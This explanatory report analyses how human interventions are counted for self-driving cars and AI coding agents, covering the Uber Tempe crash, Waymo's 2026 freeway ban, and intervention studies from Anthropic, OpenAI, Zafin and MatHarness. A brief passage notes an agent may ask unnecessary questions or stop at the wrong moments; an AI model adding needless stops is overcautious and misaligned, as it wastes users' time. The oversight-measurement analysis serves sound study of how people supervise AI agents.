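Self-driving car researchers have also used time to turn a count of interventions into a percentage. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, tested a neural network that steered a simulated car along recorded routes, about 100 miles and three hours of driving in New Jersey. An intervention occurred whenever the car drifted more than a metre from the centre line. The paper assumes that a real one would take six seconds, enough for a person to take control, re-centre the car and switch self-steering back on. The score is

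autonomy = (1 − 6*N* / *T*) × 100%

where *N* is the number of interventions and *T* is the length of the test in seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds take up 60 seconds, so the car is 90% autonomous.

This is the free-time formula with a fixed interaction effort. Ten interventions in 600 seconds make ten cycles of 60 seconds, each with 6 seconds of interaction and 54 of neglect, so free time is 90%. The corresponding fan-out would be 10, but a driver sitting in one such car could not supervise nine others. Each car needs someone watching the road during the 54 seconds of neglect too, because it gives no warning before it drifts. The score therefore measures how much of the time the network steers, even though the network may save the driver almost no attention.

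Because every intervention counts as six seconds, the percentage also contains no more information than a count per hour, but it makes the results sound better. A score of 99% over the New Jersey routes would allow 18 interventions, or one every 5.6 miles. At the same average speed, Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement in 2025 would score 99.991% and Waymo's 19,234 would score 99.9997%, so a thirtyfold difference almost disappears when expressed as a percentage.

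The six seconds were an assumption about one kind of correction, but *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a later technical report that uses the same formula, describes them as the standard time for an average unaware person to intervene. Its simulated vehicle scored 100% after completing several laps of a track without leaving the drivable area, though that test is too short to show that the vehicle never needs help.

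Weighting by time adds more when someone records how long each intervention really took. If nine of the ten interventions in the NVIDIA example lasted six seconds and the tenth lasted two minutes, the score would be 71%, not 90%. The invented robotaxi fleet in the previous section, with 500 answered requests in 1,000 trips, shows what this could mean for remote assistance. The durations below are invented too:

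| Intervention | Number | Time for each | Share of interventions | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the car's plan | 295 | 10 seconds | 59% | 15% |
| Advising a different plan | 200 | 1 minute | 40% | 61% |
| Remote driving | 4 | 5 minutes | 0.8% | 6% |
| Sending a technician | 1 | 1 hour | 0.2% | 18% |

The total is about five and a half hours, or 20 seconds per trip. The technician's single visit hardly affects the count but takes more staff time than all 295 approvals. These hours are useful to an employer planning how many people to hire, and to anyone who wants to know how much human work the fleet still depends on. Time is a poor guide to how much an intervention mattered, though, because a remote assistant can give a car the wrong answer about a stopped school bus in a few seconds.

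## What moves an intervention rate besides the system's own ability?

Any tally of interventions, whether by number or by minutes, leaves out failures in which nobody intervened and includes interventions the system didn't need. How often each occurs depends on the person supervising, so two systems of equal ability can have different intervention rates, and a worse system can have a lower rate than a better one.

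Suppose a system would fail on a share *p* of its tasks if nobody helped. Its supervisor catches a share *s* of those failures in time, and steps in needlessly on a share *f* of the tasks that would have gone well. The observed number of interventions per task is

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the share of tasks that fail without anyone stepping in is *p*(1 − *s*). Here are two invented systems, each with 100 tasks:

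| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would fail without help | 20 | 10 |
| Share of failures caught (*s*) | 50% | 90% |
| Share of good runs interrupted (*f*) | 0% | 5% |
| Interventions | 10 | 13.5 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 1 |

System A fails twice as often as system B but has a lower intervention rate. A buyer who chose A for that lower rate would get ten times as many missed failures as with B.

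The ranking is wrong only because the supervisors differ. If B's supervisor watched both systems, A would have 22 interventions and B 13.5. If A's supervisor watched both, A would have 10 and B 5. When *s* and *f* are the same for both systems, each extra percentage point of failures adds *s* − *f* points to the rate, so the worse system has the higher rate as long as the supervisor is more likely to interrupt a bad run than a good one. If a supervisor interrupts at random, *s* equals *f* and the rate contains no information about the system.

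A company that logs takeovers knows only *r*. To calculate the failure rate, it would also need *s* and *f*, since *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For system B, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or the correct 10%.

Needless interventions make up a larger share of the intervention rate as systems get better. If a system fails once in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor catches 90% of failures and interrupts 0.5% of good runs, there will be about 5.9 interventions per 1,000 tasks, of which five are needless. Halving the failures would then lower the intervention rate by only about 8%.

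### Supervisors who miss failures

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds:

- About 6 seconds before impact, the safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
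- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected the pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never correctly predicted her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake in time to avoid it. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking just to soften a crash, and relied on the driver to take over.
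- At about 1 second, the driver looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. To do so, the driver in Tempe would have had to notice the software's mistake herself, several seconds before the system reached its limit. Google's test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to an alert. A driver that fast who began to respond at the 1.2-second mark would have had about a third of a second left before impact.

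The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the driver had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. A log of takeovers would record those 19 minutes as driving without intervention, even though nobody was in a position to intervene for part of that time. A crude log might count the driver's last-moment steering as a takeover.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber could review their behaviour after a trip but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while companies such as Cruise still used two. In the NTSB's view, the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard.

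One crash isn't enough to estimate *s*, but the investigation suggests that *s* depends on staffing and oversight, which a company can change without touching its software. Complacency may also lower *s* as the system improves. Suppose engineers cut failures from 10 per 100 tasks to 5, and the supervisor, seeing fewer of them, catches 60% instead of 90%. Leaving needless interventions aside, the intervention rate falls from 9 per 100 tasks to 3. The company would report a two-thirds improvement, although failures had only halved and missed failures had doubled from 1 per 100 tasks to 2.

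### Trust and incentives

A supervisor who distrusts the system tends to step in early, which catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. Ward cites an analysis of California's first disengagement reports that found that lack of trust led drivers to intervene sooner.

This is fairly weak evidence, because the reports don't measure how much a driver trusted the car. Drivers can also be right to step in early, as Google found when it replayed its drivers' takeovers in simulation.

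Familiarity with a system can raise or lower the intervention rate. The safety driver in the Tempe crash watched too little, but experienced users of AI agents interrupt the agents more often than beginners do.

Incentives affect *s* and *f* too. Suppose system B's owner tells its supervisor to wait a little longer before taking over. Needless interventions fall from 5% of good runs to 1%, but the supervisor now catches only 80% of failures. The intervention rate drops by about a third, from 13.5 to 8.9 per 100 tasks, with no change to the software, while missed failures double from 1 to 2. The supervisor has only moved the threshold for stepping in, and nobody has falsified anything. Any threshold trades missed failures against needless interventions.

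A company that advertises its miles per disengagement has a reason to want its safety drivers to take over less readily, while a driver who expects to be blamed for a crash has a reason to take over sooner. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB criticised the company for weak oversight of drivers, poor assessment of risks and having too few people with a background in safety. Those are failures of neglect, so the crash isn't good evidence that companies press drivers to hold back. But any company judged by its takeovers has an incentive to do so, and the published rate doesn't show whether it has.

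### Harder tasks

The failure rate *p* is an average over the tasks the system happens to get, so it too changes when the tasks change, even if the system stays the same.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo director of software engineering, said that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets.

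If Dolgov is right, most freeway miles are easy, but a few unusual situations are very hard. Adding freeway miles could therefore lower a company's average number of failures per mile even though its cars would face a harder problem and new kinds of failure.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It announced the order on 17 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo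 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

Waymo's cars had made similar mistakes in the spring, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

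These cars have no safety driver, so *s* and *f* are both zero, and the takeover rate is zero however often a car fails. One passenger who saw a failure, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

California's new reports would probably miss most of these incidents too. A car that keeps driving through a closed lane isn't immobilised, and if it hits nothing, there is no crash to report. Companies have to report hard braking only during testing. That leaves police notices, which depend on an officer seeing the car and writing one.

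A count of remote assistance sessions might not have been a much better measure, since software that doesn't recognise a construction zone may not request help. Part of Waymo's remedy in June was to make more remote assistance available when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This may make the cars safer, but it would also raise the number of interventions.

The DMV and Waymo described the November incidents differently. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment. According to CBS News, the DMV also stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according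 to Potter. Waymo still suspended freeway service in its other markets also.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because they use different measures of exposure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from later recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If the fleet was still driving four million miles a week, as it was early in the year, that is about one incident per two million miles. But most of those miles were probably nowhere near a closed freeway lane. The failure rate per closed lane would be about 1% if the cars met 1,000 of them in that time, and more than 20% if they met 50. In their public statements on the ban, neither Waymo nor the DMV said how many closed lanes the cars had handled correctly.

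The DMV's order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo filed two new recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand at intersections, and Waymo had finished that software update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. On 30 November Rivers reported that the 4,488 vehicles involved still had no final fix and that Waymo was keeping them off freeways in the meantime.

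Waymo has continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. If a specialist brakes to keep the car from entering a closed lane, that counts as an intervention. The same mistake by a driverless car in October would not have counted as a takeover, because no one was at the wheel to take over.

### Remedies and what they cost

Missed failures occur in runs where nobody stepped in, so someone has to audit a sample of those runs to find them. System A has 10 missed failures in 90 such runs, and a reviewer who checked 30 of those runs at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. System B has only one missed failure in about 86 runs, and the same audit would find it only about a third of the time.

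Audits therefore take more work as systems improve. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a hidden failure, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 runs and find nothing wrong. Software can do some of this work. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, for example, so a program could have compared the cars' routes with a list of closed ramps. An audit should also check whether the supervisor was watching. Uber had a camera pointed at its driver in Tempe, but someone has to review the footage for it to be useful.

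Engineers can replay both interventions and missed failures in simulation to see whether new software would avoid the same mistake. Fortune reported that after the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB its updated software would have correctly identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers who already know about a crash can design their changes to prevent it, so one successful replay is only weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

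Outsiders can seldom run their own replays. Ward cites a study that tried to build virtual test scenarios from California's disengagement reports up to 2022. The descriptions were very repetitive, and many lacked the information needed to reconstruct what had happened. To run independent replays, a regulator would have to collect the vehicles' sensor records, which companies may regard as trade secrets and which may show passers-by.

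Fixed supervision rules deal with differences between supervisors. If the same people watch both systems under the same instructions, *s* and *f* should be roughly equal for both, and the rates should rank the systems correctly. Instructions can set the threshold for stepping in but can't keep a person alert. After Tempe, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but a second person roughly doubles the cost of staffing each car. A strict rule can also be dangerous on a public road if it makes drivers wait when their instinct is to brake.

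A company can also estimate *s* by planting failures and counting how many the supervisor catches. This is reasonable in a simulator or on a copy of a software project, but steering a real car towards a cyclist to test the driver would be too dangerous. Supervisors who know they are being tested may watch more closely than usual.

To remove the effect of task difficulty, analysts can calculate a separate rate for each kind of task and then weight the rates by a common mix. Take two more invented systems, with interventions per 100 trips:

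| | Ordinary trips | Trips through roadworks | Share of trips through roadworks | Overall rate | Rate if 20% of trips had roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 2 | 20 | 50% | 11 | 5.6 |
| System D | 3 | 30 | 10% | 5.7 | 8.4 |

System C needs less help on both kinds of trip, but its overall intervention rate is nearly twice the other system's because it drives through roadworks far more often. If both systems drove the same mix of trips, C would have the lower rate.

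Comparing systems on the same mix of tasks requires companies to record exposure for each kind of task, and California's reports never broke exposure down by road type. Narrower categories make the comparison fairer but contain fewer events, so chance affects the rates more. Someone also has to choose the common mix, and a company will probably favour one that resembles its own routes.

Publishing outcomes beside the intervention rate helps readers spot a low rate that comes from poor supervision. Outcomes also need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing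 crashes than human drivers.

Even if those claims are right, they don't address the DMV's concern about construction workers, because none of the closed-lane incidents ended in a collision. A useful list of outcomes would have to include dangerous mistakes that did no harm, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus. Tracking them can also show whether a fix has worked. Federal investigators are examining whether Waymo's software update in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

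Such mistakes are harder to count than crashes, which usually cause damage and give someone a reason to report them. A car that drives through an empty construction zone at night may leave no evidence outside the company's own logs.

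## How have human interventions been counted in the work of AI agents?

A person working with a coding agent can refuse a proposed action, stop the agent halfway, answer its questions or correct the result. All of these are interventions in the broad sense, but the few studies that count them don't count the same ones.

They also use different exposures. A session is one continuous piece of work with the agent, made up of turns. A turn starts with a message from the user and lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. During a turn the agent takes actions, such as editing a file or running a command, by making tool calls, which are requests to run software.

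Figures from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) show how these units relate. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off about 10 actions on average. One intervention per session is therefore roughly one per four turns, or one per 40 actions.

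### Interventions by Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of interventions so far. It uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but sees only isolated tool calls on the API. Claude read the records and judged things such as task complexity, because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Anthropic sells both products, so it benefits if customers believe they can leave the agent alone.

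The study's only direct count of interventions comes from Anthropic's own staff. The average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in success makes it less likely that staff intervened less because they had stopped paying attention, since the results should then have got worse. However, the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the average number of interventions appears to cover all sessions. The post doesn't include the success rates or the number of sessions. If staff had also started giving the agent more easy tasks, or splitting their work into more sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even if each task needed as much help as before.

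The post doesn't define an intervention either, and leaves details of its methods to a separate appendix. The word almost certainly means more than interrupting the agent. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, so a session would need about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions, and a typical session has four turns. Staff may have unusually long sessions, but the count seems more likely to include corrections between turns, answers to the agent's questions, or both.

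### Why interruptions and automatic approvals rise together

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on what Anthropic calls full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

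The two trends seem to conflict only if both are read as measures of trust. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has switched approvals off can correct the agent during a turn only by stopping it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

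Combining Anthropic's figures shows how much the choice of count matters. Take 100 turns of 10 actions each, and assume that users approve every action by hand unless they have switched approvals off completely:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved by hand | 800 | 600 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 805 | 609 |

Interruptions nearly double with experienced users, while interruptions and approvals combined fall by about a quarter. A researcher would therefore conclude that the agent had become less autonomous with experienced users if they counted only interruptions, but more autonomous if they also counted approvals.

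Anthropic also offers less favourable explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked. Selection probably plays a part too. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

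### When the agent stops to ask

Users' interruptions are the smaller part of the help that Claude Code gets. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these agent-initiated stops increased faster with complexity than interruptions did. Claude sorted the stops and interruptions by cause, and the most common were:

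| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
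| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

About half of the interruptions in this list point to a problem with the agent's work. Another 19% don't, because the user was satisfied, wanted to take over or had a new idea. These are similar to a safety driver switching the system off at the end of a shift. Of the agent's own stops, 23% concern access or approval. These depend on what the agent is allowed to do, so a more capable model would still have to stop for them.

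The number of agent-initiated stops also depends on training. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. An agent trained to guess instead would need fewer answers from its users but might build the wrong thing more often. Anthropic treats the extra questions on hard tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

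### Time between interventions

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, which is close to the activity time that Olsen and Wood used for robots. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this, along with the falling number of interventions by its staff, as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human nearly five hours.

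The METR estimate only weakly supports an overhang, because users have good reason to monitor an agent that fails at half of such tasks. METR's five hours are also human working time, while the 45 minutes are the agent's running time, and Anthropic itself warns that the two are not directly comparable. Running time, like neglect time in robots, can make a slower system look more autonomous. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which would do the same work in shorter turns and so look less autonomous.

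Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved. Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work, used its customers' Claude Code records. Supervision was low (30% or less) in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length.

Much of that difference may be arithmetic, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. Jellyfish's records also don't show whether a user interrupted or added helpful context. And an agent isn't always busy during a long turn. One agent in a small sample had run for more than three hours while it waited for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

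### Human involvement in single actions and decisions

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude judge from the context of each whether a human was involved. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the share may be lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

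Complex tasks can still need more help in total, even though these percentages are lower for them. If a simple edit takes five tool calls and a compiler takes 200, then at Anthropic's rates a human would be involved in about four calls for the edit and 134 for the compiler. The percentage can therefore fall with complexity on the API while interruptions and questions increase in Claude Code.

The percentages could also be too high or too low. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds. But it can't see what its customers do with the output, so a person may later check everything produced by an agent that appears to work alone.

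Its June study of expertise counted decisions instead. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A user who never approved or interrupted an action could therefore still decide most of what the agent should do.

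These measures also depend on the user. In the June study, each message from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Measured by messages per action, the same agent would look more than twice as autonomous with experts. But after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up its five-point expertise scale added only about 9% to the number of actions per message. Over four steps that compounds to about 41%, so most of the raw gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions.

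The longer runs did not have worse results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%.

### Interventions per software request

Sessions are an awkward unit for measuring intervention rates because users can end one and start another whenever they like. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) instead counts interventions per enhancement request, which is a request for a new or improved software feature. All six authors work for Zafin, a banking software company, and were evaluating AIOS, the company's own platform for managing AI agents.

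Their sample was 49 real requests over about two months, from two large programs that Zafin maintains. They define a human intervention as an occasion when a person must steer, correct or guide the workflow:

| | Pricing program | Deal-negotiation program | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Mean interventions | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Median interventions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean execution cycles | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
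| Median execution cycles | 5 | 4 | 5 |

An execution cycle is one round of work by the platform or a person. The mean number of interventions is higher than the median, so a few requests probably needed a lot of help. The difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance. If interventions were independent events, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5, which is larger than the difference.

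Counting interventions per cycle would not show which program needed less help. Dividing mean interventions by mean cycles gives 0.45 for the pricing program and 0.28 for the deal-negotiation program, but dividing the medians gives 0.4 and 0.5, which reverses the order.

In AIOS, a person may review the request, the plan and the result, and an agent can pause a request to ask a question. It isn't clear which of these count as interventions. Daya and colleagues call the measure "user-initiated interventions" in their list of metrics, which seems to exclude the agent's questions, but they also include occasions when a human had to "clarify". Routine approval at all three reviews would alone produce three interventions per request, about the same as the reported mean.

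They also report that people intervened in "almost every case", so at least one request apparently needed no help, but they don't say how many did. AIOS reduced effort by an estimated 53% on average. The developers made that estimate with their team leader's agreement, and the study didn't measure code quality. The intervention count is more useful as a description of how Zafin works than as evidence of how good its agents are.

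### Corrections that people make only once

A run that lasts for weeks gives people time to fix a fault permanently. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded every human intervention during one such run. MatHarness is a system of AI agents for computational materials science, and most of its developers work for the company Prentis AI. The researchers had it study how molecules that stick to a copper-zinc catalyst change the mix of metals at the catalyst's surface. Over about two weeks and 13,679 tool calls, it planned and ran the simulations and wrote a paper on the results.

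People could intervene only by adding a message to the system's record or by approving or rejecting a proposal. They weren't allowed to edit files or give instructions off the record, so the count should be complete. There were 16 interventions:

| Intervention | Number | Would a new run need it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the initial specification | 1 | Yes |
| Approving a choice or settling an escalated problem | 9 | Probably |
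| Steering the goal | 2 | Probably |
| Correcting a local fault | 3 | Not for the same fault |
| Restricting the method | 1 | Not for the same fault |

The team turned each of the four technical fixes into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for the agents, and none of the four problems came back. The other 12 interventions were about what to study and which path to take. If a second run needed the same 12 and no new fixes, the total would fall by a quarter, from 16 to 12, and further debugging would not reduce it any more.

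This distinction makes a falling intervention rate easier to interpret. When people correct a fault once and the correction lasts, the system has become more independent. But approvals continue for as long as the system's designers want a person to decide, however good the system's proposals are, and they could stop overnight if the designers removed the requirement.

But the evidence is thin. Fei and colleagues report a single run and acknowledge they don't know how much another would differ. A study of a different material would probably bring new faults, so the number of technical fixes might not fall to zero. Fei and colleagues also seem to credit one fix to both the humans and the system. They list a rule for resuming interrupted calculations among the fixes that came out of human interventions, but elsewhere describe the system finding that fault and writing the rule by itself.

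MatHarness also has an automated auditor, which caught a mistake in the draft paper's central claim. The draft attributed an effect to the shape of the catalyst's surface, but the two surfaces it compared also had different amounts of the molecule on them. If a human reviewer had caught this, the count would have been 17 interventions. One AI agent correcting another doesn't count as human help, so the count might understate how often the main agent goes wrong.

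### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. In the previous six months, over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, a term the paper does not define. Another AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

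The hours are an estimate of how long a human would need for the task, so the finding is about difficult tasks, some of which an agent might finish in minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described the hours correctly, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours", which would make the finding about long unattended runs.

OpenAI's figure also counts a task the same whether the researcher stepped in once or 20 times. It covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any failure that a person tried to prevent.

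The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different measure, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The remaining 65% of the longer tasks in October include failures and tasks that succeeded with help.

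The figures from OpenAI's two reports can be combined if both used the same definitions. Agents completed 13% of the longer tasks alone in March, and over half of the successes on such tasks involved an intervention. If that share also held in March, more than 26% of the longer tasks succeeded, with or without help.

The rate at which agents succeeded on their own varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rate between August and October was 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

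An overall average can rise just because researchers delegate more monitoring and less programming to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so the improvement could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

Anthropic uses a looser measure for its own research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. A task can count as led even if people step in several times, so the 26% isn't a rate of unaided work and can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46%.

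Both companies sell their agents, so they have reasons to present them as increasingly independent. But not all of OpenAI's figures are flattering, and it has argued that AI companies should have to report such measurements publicly.

### Which figures can be compared?

The next table puts the main counts side by side:

| Source | What it counts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own staff | Interventions, which the post doesn't define | Session | 5.4, later 3.3 |
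| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Times the user stops the agent | Turn | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Use of full auto-approval | Session | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Anthropic, API | Any sign of human involvement | Tool call | 87% on simple tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Anthropic, June study | Decisions that the user makes | Decision | 70% of planning, 20% of execution |
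| Jellyfish Research | Time when a person is active | Length of turn | 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns |
| Daya and colleagues | Steering, correcting or guiding | Enhancement request | Mean 2.9, median 2 |
| Fei and colleagues | Every human message or approval, including the first | One two-week run | 16 |
| OpenAI, September | At least one intervention, undefined | Successful task of 4 to 8 human hours | Over half |
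| OpenAI, November | Success without help | Task of 4 to 8 human hours | 13%, later 35% |

Zafin's 2.9 interventions can't be compared directly with the 3.3 among Anthropic's staff, because one request at Zafin runs from a description of a feature to working software, which could take many sessions. MatHarness's total of 16 isn't directly comparable with Zafin's figure either, because it covers two weeks of research and includes the initial specification, which the other studies don't appear to count.

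Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The definition of an intervention presumably stayed the same when Anthropic compared August with December, or new users with experienced ones, and when OpenAI compared March with October, but the tasks and users may have changed. Anthropic's comparison of agent-initiated stops with interruptions is stronger because both come from the same product over the same period.

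Zafin and OpenAI both looked at finished tasks, and in both samples people intervened in at least half of them. Zafin reported a median of two interventions per request, and OpenAI found at least one intervention in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two companies shouldn't be ranked on these figures, because Zafin didn't report how long its requests would have taken a human.

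Most of these counts cover mainly programming or research. The broadest is Anthropic's API sample, in which software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent, and the post gives no separate figures for human involvement in them. Supervision may be quite different in other fields. A programmer can let an agent finish and then run the tests, but checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as writing it.

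## Could interventions per task replace declared levels for AI agents?

The car industry has one widely used set of levels, but developers of AI agents have several (Lassiter and Bent set out four), and they don't agree on the terms. In a scheme by Morris and colleagues, a Level 2 AI is a "consultant" that helps when asked. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the consultant is the user, and the agent is at Level 3. A count of interventions per task might seem to avoid this confusion, but it could replace levels only if it did the same job.

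### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Their five levels describe the user's part in the work:

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Directs everything, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, shares the work and can take over any part |
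| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

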